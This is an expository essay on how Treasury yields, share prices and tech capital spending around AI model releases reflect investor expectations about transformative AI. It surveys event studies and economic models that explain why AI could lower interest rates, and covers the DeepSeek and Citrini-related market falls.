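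These small changes add up. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would fall by 1.47 percentage points, so someone who started out expecting 2% growth would end up expecting only about 0.5%, during a period of rapid progress in AI. On the other reading, the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) would fall by 2.93 points. Since that chance cannot fall below zero, investors must have started with an annual chance of at least 2.93%, unless other news raised it in the meantime. An annual chance of 2.93% amounts to a 45% chance over twenty years.

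Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible. One such assumption is that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible situation.

The history of real yields is another reason for caution. If each release lowered yields by 10 basis points and the effect lasted, 30 releases would have lowered them by three percentage points. But the thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, so other forces would have had to raise it by about four points. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the effects faded after the six weeks in the study, or that the estimates are too large.

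### How the conclusions changed

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 in the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, which appeared in July 2025. They found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average and concluded that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about the effects of AI on growth. They also estimated that, if a lower chance of an extreme outcome explained the whole fall, each release had reduced the annual chance of such an outcome by 0.132 points.

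By September 2025 the paper had its present title, and the estimate had risen to 0.208 points. Andrews and Farboodi explained in a footnote that the earlier figure was a mistake, because it came from a longer sample that also included releases from 2022 and 2025. The September version relied on median changes, which are less sensitive to a few extreme events. The fall was large in 2023 but only marginally significant in 2024, and it was no longer significant by the end of the window.

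Both 2025 versions also tested whether yields moved more than usual, in either direction, around the releases, and found that they did not. Andrews and Farboodi had expected the opposite pattern, with unusually large moves but no consistent direction, since some releases should please investors and others disappoint them. If releases brought a lot of news about the economy's future, yields should have moved more than usual, unless the effect was too small to detect among the other things that move bonds.

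Readers took the 2025 results as bad news for AI. The blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract by Andrews and Farboodi and answered the question in the title with "No". An MIT Sloan article said bond prices had fallen, but the finding was that yields fell, which means prices rose. A 2026 blog post from The Two Cents, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, questioned the pessimistic reading.

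The 2026 version more cautiously says that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and leaves open whether they expect faster or slower growth. In the simple economic model, the fall in yields suggests that they expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, but in other models it is consistent with expecting faster growth. When the releases are split by forecasts, yields fall mostly when AI seems to be progressing faster, so disappointment with the technology is a poor explanation. Andrews and Farboodi had already doubted this explanation in September 2025, because forecast arrival dates for a weaker form of AGI moved earlier around the releases.

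### Open and closed models

The choice of laboratories matters a great deal. All 30 releases in the 2026 study are of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's services or its partners. Other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between November 2022 and August 2025.

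Between 10 and 15 trading days after the release of a closed model, thirty-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than at the start of the window. After the release of an open-weight model, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher over the same period. For all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero. The pattern for TIPS was similar but weaker.

The evidence for a difference between open and closed releases is stronger than the evidence for a rise around open-weight releases. When Björkegren shuffled the "open" and "closed" labels at random, the shuffled groups rarely differed as much as the real ones. But in a version of the analysis using median changes, the rise mostly stayed within the range that random dates produced.

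An effect of openness would be hard to explain by technical progress alone, because open-weight and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that open-weight models might lead a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates, or that investors might expect these models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Neither a model's Arena score nor its distance from the best model at the time explained the pattern, although open-weight models tend to be less capable. Among open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies, it made no meaningful difference whether the developer was Chinese.

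Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases around which the Metaculus forecast moved earlier and those around which it moved later. This seems to contradict the main result of the 2026 study. Both findings could be right if the direction in which the forecast moves matters only for closed models. Björkegren's estimates for closed models alone fit this explanation, but they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 dates from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, yields still fell around releases where the forecast moved earlier, but the result was less significant.

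Overlap is an even greater problem with 47 releases. With 15-day windows, only about one trading day in seven between the first and last windows falls outside all of them, and about half of those days are in the spring of 2023. This leaves few ordinary days for measuring how yields move when no model is coming out. Some open and closed releases are also almost impossible to separate. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so nearly every day in one window is also in the other.

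### Leaks before the release

In the 2026 study, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. If they fell in response to the models, some investors must have learned about the models before they were released.

Some people outside the laboratories had early access to models. METR, which tests AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. However, seven days is too short to explain a fall in yields that began two or three weeks before a release, and most testers have no obvious way to move the Treasury market. Polymarket's contract on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise only four days before the release, although information about the model's quality had been leaking for months.

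Andrews and Farboodi expect leaks to make their estimates too small, because some of the news reaches the market before the window opens. A wider window captures more of the leaks but also more unrelated news. Prices can also respond late. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on January 27, 2025, and press reports blamed DeepSeek's R1 model, which had come out a week earlier. Because news can leak before a release and prices can respond late, almost any movement within several weeks could look like a reaction.

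### A bank collapse and the small number of events

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude. When banks fail, investors often move money into Treasuries, which lowers yields. If the panic lowered yields by 60 basis points during the window for that release date, that one date would lower a simple average over 30 dates by 2 basis points, which is a fifth of an average fall of 10 basis points.

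Yields still fall around the releases with earlier forecasts when any single date is left out, and the fall remains at least marginally significant on some days of the window. When some combinations of two or three dates are dropped, yields still fall, but the result is no longer significant. The bank's collapse therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but a few unusual months could explain why it looks so strong.

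Dropping dates would not help if laboratories tended to release models near other events that move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi also drew their random dates from the dates of central-bank meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and economic data releases. The falls in long-term bond yields around model releases with earlier forecasts were still unusual by comparison. The falls at longer maturities also remained after adjusting for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. These checks make a coincidence with scheduled news less likely, but none would rule out the effect of an unscheduled event, such as a sudden change in trade policy.

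The first version of the paper left out 2025, partly because of trade policy. Tariff announcements and other changes in US economic policy began that year. Adding 2025 doubled the number of dates, but many other things could have moved yields that year. Andrews and Farboodi checked three periods separately (the end of 2022 through 2023, 2024, and 2025), and yields fell around releases with earlier forecasts in all three. However, only three releases in 2024 had earlier forecasts, so the agreement between periods is weaker evidence than it sounds.

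Even the date of a release can be a matter of judgment. The 2025 versions date xAI's Grok 1.5 to March 28, 2024, when the company announced it, while the 2026 version dates it to May 15. Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to January 2025, and OpenAI's o1 moved from December to September 2024 because the later version counts the preview. Each choice is defensible, but with so few events, moving a handful of dates by several weeks can affect the result.

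The precision of an average improves with the square root of the number of independent events, so halving its error would take about 120 well-separated releases. If laboratories keep releasing models as often as they did in 2025, most of the windows around new releases will overlap with others and add much less information.

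## Why AI could raise growth and still lower interest rates

Treasury yields fell around the AI releases that brought forecasts forward. The Ramsey rule implies that investors saw those releases as a sign of slower growth, or of a smaller chance of doom or abundance. Economists have since proposed several other explanations, in which investors expect AI to speed up growth but still accept lower yields.

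### When bond buyers lose out

Interest rates depend on the prospects of the people who trade bonds, and AI might make those people poorer while making others rich. The Ramsey rule leaves this out because it treats the whole economy as one person.

In Maresca's 2026 model, AI that automates most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11% a year but lowers the risk-free rate to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, wealth shifts towards people who hold risky assets. The households that set the price of safe bonds miss those gains, and their labor may also lose value, so they save more.

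Suppose workers consume 60 units this year and the owners of AI companies consume 40. Next year the workers consume 59 and the owners 52. The economy grows by 11%, but the workers' consumption falls by 1.7%. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of about −0.7% for the workers and 31% for the owners.

If the interest rate were between those two, the owners would want to borrow from the workers, which would push the rate up. The rate would stay near the workers' figure only if the owners couldn't borrow much, or if their fortunes were so uncertain that they wanted safe savings too. Uncertainty would have to be extreme to keep the rate that low by itself. Under the variance formula that Chow and colleagues use, owners who expect 30% growth would accept a rate of zero only if the standard deviation of that growth were about 79 percentage points.

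*Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* uses a related mechanism to explain why real interest rates fell in past decades. As fewer people own shares, the consumption of those who do becomes more volatile, so they buy bonds for protection. Workers also buy bonds for protection as their wages become less stable.

A year before his 2026 paper, Maresca had reached nearly the opposite result. In the model of Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI replaces all human labor on arrival, and each household receives a share of the AI labor that depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

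share of household i = (k_i / K)^λ / average of (k_j / K)^λ over all households

Here k_i is the household's capital, K is the average across households, and λ measures how strongly a household's wealth affects how much AI labor it gets. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor. If λ is 0, all households get the same amount.

Only capital counts in this formula, so a household that lends money gives up a claim on future AI labor. Roughly,

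interest rate = return on capital + p × v

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year and v is the value today of the AI labor that an extra dollar of capital would bring. If p is 3% and v is $4, lenders want 12 percentage points more than capital itself earns. With λ at 1 and forecasts of AI's arrival from Metaculus and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Maresca gets one-year interest rates of 10% to 16%. With λ at 0, the rate is about 3%. Everyone saves more in the hope of getting ahead, and nobody does.

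The direction of AI's effect on interest rates depends on whether bond buyers can invest in the gains. In the 2025 model, they can move money freely from bonds to capital, so bonds must offer a competitive return. In the 2026 model, the gains go largely to other people, and bond buyers save because they expect to be poorer.

Real yields are strong evidence against the 2025 version. The ten-year real rate was about 1.8% in spring 2026, and just two years of 10% real rates would have pushed it higher unless investors expected negative rates afterwards. The 2026 version is much harder to refute. It predicts lower yields at every maturity, which is what happened around the AI releases, but the predicted effect is small even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Small falls in yields could have many other causes.

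### A savings glut among the rich

Lower rates are also possible if the people who buy bonds get richer. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, workers spend everything they earn, and capitalists own all the assets. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is

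R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the capitalists' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2% to 1%. AI adds to W because it does work that people used to do, and the income from that work goes to the owners of the machines.

In Caballero's model, the interest rate rises before it falls. The economy starts with little AI capital and reaches the wealthier state only if investors are over-optimistic for a time, expecting an excess return on capital that never comes. Their optimism raises the price of capital and sets off an investment boom, and the interest rate has to rise before capitalists will postpone enough spending to finance it. If companies have built enough capital by the time the evidence dispels the optimism, that capital remains and the rate settles below its level before the boom. Otherwise, the economy returns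 to where it started.

The model's distinctive prediction is that AI can move the yields on shorter and longer bonds in opposite directions. Suppose the interest rate would be 2% forever without AI, and an AI boom raises it to 4% for eight years and then lowers it to 1%. The ten-year yield rises to 3.4%, while the thirty-year yield falls to 1.8%.

Caballero interprets the fall in long-term yields around AI releases as news about the low rates his model predicts after the boom. But Andrews and Farboodi found that, around the releases that brought forecasts forward, yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities, where the boom should have raised them. The level of yields also fits the model poorly. The average real rate implied for years 11 to 30 rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.0% in spring 2026. Government borrowing may explain that rise, but yields show no sign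 yet of the low rates that should follow the boom.

### Safer government debt

The explanations so far treat Treasuries as safe. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue in a post on The Two Cents that Treasuries are partly a bet on economic growth, because the government repays its debt out of future budget surpluses.

Growth increases tax revenue much more than it increases spending. As a rule of thumb, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Spending changes less because Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments rise with prices rather than wages once a person has retired.

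Lustig and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make the federal debt worth $1.3 trillion more, about 4% of its market value of $32.1 trillion. With an extra 0.5 points, the debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. For both estimates, they assume that interest rates rise roughly one for one with productivity growth in the long run. With interest rates held fixed, the gain from an extra 0.1 points would be $2.5 trillion. In their account, growth still raises the safe interest rate, as the Ramsey rule implies, but Treasury yields fall because investors demand less compensation for the government's weak finances.

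The post gives inconsistent figures for how far an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower yields: about 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another. It reports that ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 AI releases. On either figure, investors would have needed to raise their forecast of annual growth by only about 0.01 percentage points per release to explain that drop. That is easier to believe than the 0.049-point cut that a standard model requires.

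If Treasuries became safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year default insurance around the releases, apart from some movement early in the window, although five-year Treasury yields fell. This evidence is weaker than it first seems, because Lustig and colleagues' explanation doesn't rely on a lower risk of default. They attribute the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and a greater willingness to pay for the convenience of Treasuries.

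Other bonds are a better test. Lower expected inflation can't explain why inflation-protected yields fell, and a smaller premium on long-term bonds can't easily explain why they fell most at short maturities. If investors had come to value Treasuries more highly than other safe bonds, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but around the releases with earlier forecasts it narrowed slightly, if anything.

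The budget gains may also be smaller than the CBO's rules imply. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, lists five forces that could offset them. People might live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers might need income support, higher interest rates could make the debt more expensive, and an AI arms race could raise defense spending. The fifth is that income may move from labor to capital, which the government taxes less. Maresca's 2026 model and Caballero's both assume such a shift, so their explanations partly undermine this one. Congress could also use the gains to cut taxes, as Lustig and colleagues say it did with the late-1990s surpluses in 2001 and 2003.

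Even if the account is right, it applies only to modest changes in growth. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, lists estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. For changes of that size, better public finances could outweigh the usual effect of growth on interest rates. But once investors consider government debt perfectly safe, more growth can't make it safer. Growth of 30% a year would still raise the safe interest rate, and by far more than removing any premium for fiscal risk could offset.

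### New goods and comparisons with other people

The Ramsey rule also assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Philip Trammell's objection is that AI may bring new goods that keep money valuable. A small change to the rule makes his point more precise. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over n different goods, and the benefit of an extra dollar depends on how much they already spend on each one. If the number of goods grows at a rate of g_n, the interest rate is

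r = ρ + (g − g_n)/σ

If spending and the number of goods both grow by 30% a year, people spend no more on each good, and the interest rate stays at ρ. If spending grows by 30% and the number of goods by 28%, the rate is the same as with 2% growth and no new goods. If the number of goods grows faster than spending, the rate falls below ρ. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* makes a similar argument about quality. If prices stay the same but goods get much better, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later than it does now, so people should save more.

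Real interest rates have tended to rise with expected growth, which is some evidence against the extreme version of the argument, since it suggests that new goods have not usually cancelled the whole effect. It is hard to know whether they would during an AI boom, partly because official statistics don't record g_n. The argument also explains flat yields more easily than falling ones. For a new AI model to lower yields, investors would have to conclude from it that the variety or quality of goods will improve faster than spending grows.

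Interest rates might also not rise if people mainly care about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, but this depends on how they compare. Someone who wants to be $1,000 ahead of the neighbors values an extra dollar as much in a rich society as in a poor one. If everyone compares this way, growth doesn't affect interest rates. But if people want to be a certain percentage ahead, an extra $1,000 matters much less when the neighbors spend $1 million a year than when they spend $50,000. The rate is then ρ + g, as in the Ramsey rule with σ = 1. Percentage comparisons seem more natural when incomes multiply many times over, so concern for relative consumption is probably the weakest reason to expect low rates.

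### Saving as a precaution

Uncertainty about the future gives people a reason to save even if they expect to be richer on average. Suppose consumption will either grow by 25% or fall by 17% next year, with equal chances, so average growth is 4%. If σ is 1, an extra dollar next year is worth 20% less than today in the good case and about 20% more in the bad one, so on average it is worth about the same as today. With ρ at 1%, the interest rate is about 1%, compared with about 5% if growth of 4% were certain.

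In the formula that Chow and colleagues use, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by V/(2σ^2), where V is the variance of growth. If σ is 1 and there is no uncertainty to begin with, a standard deviation of growth of about 24 percentage points would offset the effect on the interest rate of a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5%. Offsetting a rise from 2% to 30% would take a standard deviation of about 75 points.

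Much less uncertainty is needed if it concerns the growth rate over decades rather than a single year, because the errors accumulate. If investors don't know the long-run growth rate and their uncertainty has a standard deviation of s, the yield on a bond that pays in h years falls by

s^2 × h / (2σ^2)

With s at 3 percentage points and σ at 1, the ten-year yield falls by about 0.45 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by 1.35. This effect can keep a large rise in expected growth from showing up in yields. It helps explain why fast but risky growth raises the safe rate so little in Wachter and Wachter's model. Safe bonds also become more attractive when investors fear an AI disaster that people survive, a fear the economist Andrew Chen includes in a 2026 model.

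However, precautionary saving probably doesn't explain how yields moved around AI releases. It should have lowered the most distant rates more than the others, and Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign of that.

### Borrowing to build data centers

These explanations concern people's willingness to save, but interest rates also depend on how much companies want to borrow. A company invests as long as the return on new equipment, after wear and tear, exceeds the interest rate. If AI makes equipment more productive, companies want to invest more, and interest rates rise until saving matches investment. The return normally falls as companies build more. Caballero points out that AI can delay this decline, because each data center adds labor as well as capital and so keeps other equipment productive.

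In June 2026, an investor quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) estimated AI spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and expected it to approach $1 trillion in 2027. In Axios's *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), fund managers said that technology companies' bonds were competing with long-term Treasuries and pushing yields up. This competition is limited because many institutions can hold only so many corporate bonds. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) also notes that yields on many of the companies' bonds have been rising relative to Treasury yields, which makes the bonds less of a substitute. Even if companies borrowed $800 billion a year for AI, that would be only about 2.5% of the value of the federal debt.

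If this force dominated, yields should have risen around AI releases, but they fell. One possible reason is that good news can make companies delay investment. A company that expects much better chips next year may postpone a data center it can't easily convert, as Andrews and Farboodi note when they discuss earlier research on irreversible investment. But widespread delay is hard to believe given the spending figures for 2026. A more plausible reason is that a new model may change investors' views within days, while the resulting borrowing takes place over months or years and so hardly shows in an event study.

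The effects of investment demand and extra saving on interest rates could also cancel out. Christensen and Rudebusch found that AI news explained none of the rise in the natural interest rate since 2020. That could mean investors expect little from AI, or that they expect a great deal and the effects on saving and borrowing offset each other.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen after good news about AI.

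| Explanation | What should happen after good news about AI |
|---|---|
| Bond buyers lose out | People who own few shares expect lower pay and spend less, while shareholders spend more |
| Savings glut | Short-term real rates rise and distant ones fall, while wealthy households save a growing share of their income |
| Safer government debt | Yields fall most in heavily indebted countries, and Treasuries gain value relative to other safe bonds |
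| New goods | Real rates stay low even after growth has clearly sped up |
| Precaution | The most distant yields fall furthest, and forecasters' estimates of long-run growth spread out |
| Investment demand | Real yields rise as companies announce larger spending plans |

Household surveys would be especially useful because the first two explanations differ on workers' earnings. In Caballero's model, wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails, whereas Maresca's 2026 model works best if the workers who buy bonds expect to earn less. Comparing countries would test the fiscal explanation. If yields fell as much in a country with little public debt as in the United States, safer government debt would be unlikely to explain the fall.

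Yields can still put an upper limit on the probability that investors assign to human extinction, because none of these explanations gives people a reason to save for a future in which everyone is dead. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year yield. The real yield was 1.8% in spring 2026, so without that risk it would have had to be about −5.1%. Rates don't fall that far in Maresca's 2026 model, where the safe rate reaches a low of about zero, or in Caballero's formula, where the long-run rate is always positive.

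No comparable limit applies to AI that makes the economy grow quickly and leaves people alive. Suppose certainty that such AI will arrive would raise the thirty-year yield by 4 percentage points in one model and lower it by 0.5 points in another. If the probability investors assign to its arrival rises by 10 percentage points, the yield rises by 0.4 points in the first model and falls by 0.05 points in the second. A researcher who doesn't know which model is right can't tell from a small fall in yields whether investors now expect AI sooner or later than they did before.

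## What share prices and AI investment imply

Unlike a bond, which pays fixed amounts, a share gives its owner part of a company's future profits, so news that AI will speed up growth can raise its price directly. The same news can also raise the return investors demand, which lowers the price, so share prices are as hard to interpret as bond yields. Another problem is that the profits from AI may go to companies that the public can't buy shares in, or competition may pass the gains on to customers.

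### Why a high price is ambiguous

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of D next year, dividends will then grow at a rate of g a year forever, and investors demand an annual return of r. Discounting each dividend gives a price of

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)^2 + D(1 + g)^2/(1 + r)^3 + ...

If r is greater than g, this simplifies to

P = D / (r − g)

With r at 8% and g at 5%, the share costs 33 times its next dividend. If investors raise their growth forecast to 6%, it costs 50 times the dividend. But it also costs 50 times the dividend if their forecast stays at 5% and they accept a return of 7%.

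Growth and the required return also tend to rise together. If dividends grow as fast as consumption and investors want no extra return for risk, the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, gives

r − g = ρ + g × (1/σ − 1)

Whether faster growth raises share prices then depends on σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The table shows the price as a multiple of the next dividend, with ρ at 3%.

| σ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% |
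|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |

If σ is 0.5, the required return rises twice as fast as growth, so news of faster growth lowers share prices. If σ is 1, the two rise equally and share prices don't change. Economists use values above and below 1, so the theory doesn't determine whether such news raises or lowers share prices.

The risk of extinction raises the required return and lowers share prices, as it does bond prices. With σ at 2, suppose investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 4% and also begin to expect a 1% annual chance of extinction. The share still costs 50 times its dividend, although investors now expect a very different future. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, Chow and colleagues find in the 2026 version of their paper that AI has an ambiguous effect on the equity premium, partly because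 misaligned AI could destroy the value of shares.

Dividends may also grow more slowly than the economy. If σ is 1 and the economy grows by 6% a year, the required return is 9%. A company whose dividends grow by only 2%, because new competitors take most of the gains, would then cost 14 times its dividend. An economic boom can therefore lower the price of most existing shares.

Wachter and Wachter nevertheless use the formula to estimate expected growth for the S&P 500. In May 2026 the index cost about 94 times its annual dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. For the required return, they add an assumed equity premium of 5% to a thirty-year real yield of 2.7% and round the total up to 8%. They conclude that investors expect real dividend growth of about 7% a year. Without the rounding, the estimate is 6.6%, and an equity premium of 3% would lower it to 4.6%. Later in the same paper they set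 σ to 1, which keeps the price of a claim on all future consumption at 49.5 times current consumption whatever people expect from AI. Expected growth can be inferred from a high price only if the required return is known, and most of the required return used here is the assumed equity premium.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

People may also pay a lot for AI shares because they expect AI to make them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a typical household that faces a small annual chance of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by half but also halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption falls to 75% of its previous level (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy.

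With the risk aversion Chen assumes, a dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before (0.75^−4). Dividends from listed AI companies also rise about 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. AI shares therefore act as insurance, because they pay more when the household needs money more. If the annual chance of a singularity is 0.1%, AI shares cost 10.4 times their dividends and other shares 9.8 times. If the chance is 1%, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3.

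In this model, higher AI share prices can therefore reflect more fear of displacement. Fear of extinction lowers them, because insurance has no value if nobody survives to collect it. If a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the multiples at a 1% annual chance of a singularity fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline and a set of tests supplied by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen writes in the preface that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as stated. That mistake doesn't affect the share prices. A more important weakness is that the result depends heavily on the size of the displacement, which Chen chose for illustration.

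In Wachter and Wachter's model, an AI boom makes investors richer, so they demand a higher return for holding shares that pay best in a boom. In Chen's model, investors accept a lower return on AI shares because the shares protect them against losses from a boom. The models differ on whether the people who set share prices would gain or lose from an AI boom, as the models of interest rates did.

### Comparing companies

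Comparing two companies' share prices avoids some of these problems. If investors demand a higher return on all shares, both prices fall, and much of the effect cancels out. Some of it remains because the two prices can fall by different proportions. A one-point rise in r lowers a share's price by a third if r − g was 2%, but by only a sixth if r − g was 5%.

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison, studies the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Eisfeldt and colleagues took 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations and had an OpenAI model judge whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task took without lowering its quality. They averaged these scores for each occupation and used millions of public employee profiles to estimate how exposed each listed company's workforce was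 to these tools.

They then sorted companies into five groups by exposure. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed group returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than those in the least exposed group, which added up to almost 5%. In the first version of the study, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), the gap was over 9% by the end of March 2023.

The result was the same without technology companies, which might have gained because they sell AI products. It also held among companies in the same industry. The most likely explanation is that investors expected companies to save on wages. Share prices responded more when AI could do the core tasks of a company's jobs, and employers later advertised fewer of the most exposed jobs. In real estate, however, the more exposed companies did worse than the less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors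 to replace them.

A single two-week period is weak evidence. This one also included a US inflation report and a Federal Reserve meeting, and companies with many office workers may respond to interest rates differently from factories and restaurants. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for common patterns in share returns, which makes it less likely that interest rates explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

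Later evidence suggests that relative share prices do contain information about AI and jobs. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely US companies' share prices moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. Job postings later grew more slowly at companies whose shares tended to rise when agent use grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure predicted 2.1% lower growth in postings over six months and 3.2% over nine. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and remained after the researchers accounted for how exposed each company's occupations were to AI.

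These comparisons provide evidence about who gains from AI, but much less about when transformative AI will arrive, because a company can save on wages with the AI that already exists.

### The DeepSeek fall

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. R1 came close to the best American models on many tests, and DeepSeek had reported very low training costs for the model it was built on. Investors apparently worried that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

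A small change in long-run expectations can cause a fall of this size. If Nvidia's r − g was 3%, lowering expected long-run growth by only about 0.6 percentage points would reduce the price by 17%. A temporary loss of profits or a higher required return could also cause the same fall.

Cheaper AI helps people who want to use it, but it hurts a chip company if customers buy fewer chips. Nvidia's share price fell on news that a powerful model could be trained cheaply, so someone who treated the price as a measure of AI progress would have wrongly concluded that progress had slowed. Lower costs can also increase total demand for chips by making more uses worthwhile. The feared collapse in demand didn't happen in 2025, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on data centers and other equipment, up from $226 billion in 2024.

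### Software shares and the Citrini essay

Early in 2026, investors sold shares in software companies. The press called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the business of renting out programs online. One fear was that customers would use AI agents to build their own software, or to do the work without it. Not everyone found this convincing. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) cites a CNBC report of February 6 with a headline about whether the fall in share prices was an "illogical" panic.

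Stocks fell again on February 23, with sharp losses in the Dow Jones index and in software and payments companies, after a small research firm, Citrini Research, published an essay called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. According to Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, the essay described a future in which AI agents had replaced so many office workers by June 2028 that consumer spending collapsed, followed by a financial crisis and a steep fall in the S&P 500. The essay was presented as a scenario rather than a prediction.

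Storm points out that the essay said nothing substantially different from what leaders of AI companies had been saying for months. Under the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, an essay without new facts shouldn't move prices. Storm attributes the reaction to overvalued shares and nervous investors, quoting Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*, who described an expensive market "looking for an excuse to fall". But investors may also have known the facts without thinking through what they meant for particular companies until a vivid story prompted them to.

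The pattern of losses across companies is some evidence that AI was more than an excuse for the fall. Borri and colleagues cite a study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that shares in companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse around the launch of plug-ins for Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent for office work. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a small study of three dates in early 2026, found its clearest pattern around February 24, when many companies attracted unusual attention but only some saw their shares fall sharply. This suggests that investors were distinguishing between business models. Neither result can show whether the investors were right, or why the fall came on that particular day.

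In 2022 investors bid up companies whose workers' tasks AI could do, but in 2026 they sold companies whose products AI might replace. The same advance can lower a software company's wage bill and let its customers replace its product, so its share price can fall because investors expect more capable AI. In the Citrini scenario, almost the whole stock market falls for that reason.

### What the spending implies

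Company managers also reveal their beliefs by how much they invest. Wachter and Wachter use the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of the same five technology companies.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | Company accounts |
| 2024 | $226 billion | Company accounts |
| 2025 | $381 billion | Company accounts |
| 2026 | $755 billion | Mostly company forecasts |
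| 2027 | $1,090 billion | Wachter and Wachter's estimate |

They ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify this spending. In their model, a company adds data centers until the last one earns just enough to cover a 15% return and 25% annual wear. The number of data centers it wants then rises in proportion to productivity.

Before the boom, the five companies were spending $155 billion a year. If that only replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Let x be the factor by which productivity, and therefore desired capital, has increased. Over 2024 to 2027, the companies must replace the first year's wear, expand from 1 to x times the original capital, and then replace the wear on the larger amount for three more years:

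total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x)

Spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives x = 2.69, the basis for the claim that productivity in the AI sector has jumped 2.7-fold. The estimate relies on a forecast for 2027 that no company has published. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, x would be about 2.4.

The next step depends much less on data. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

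| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

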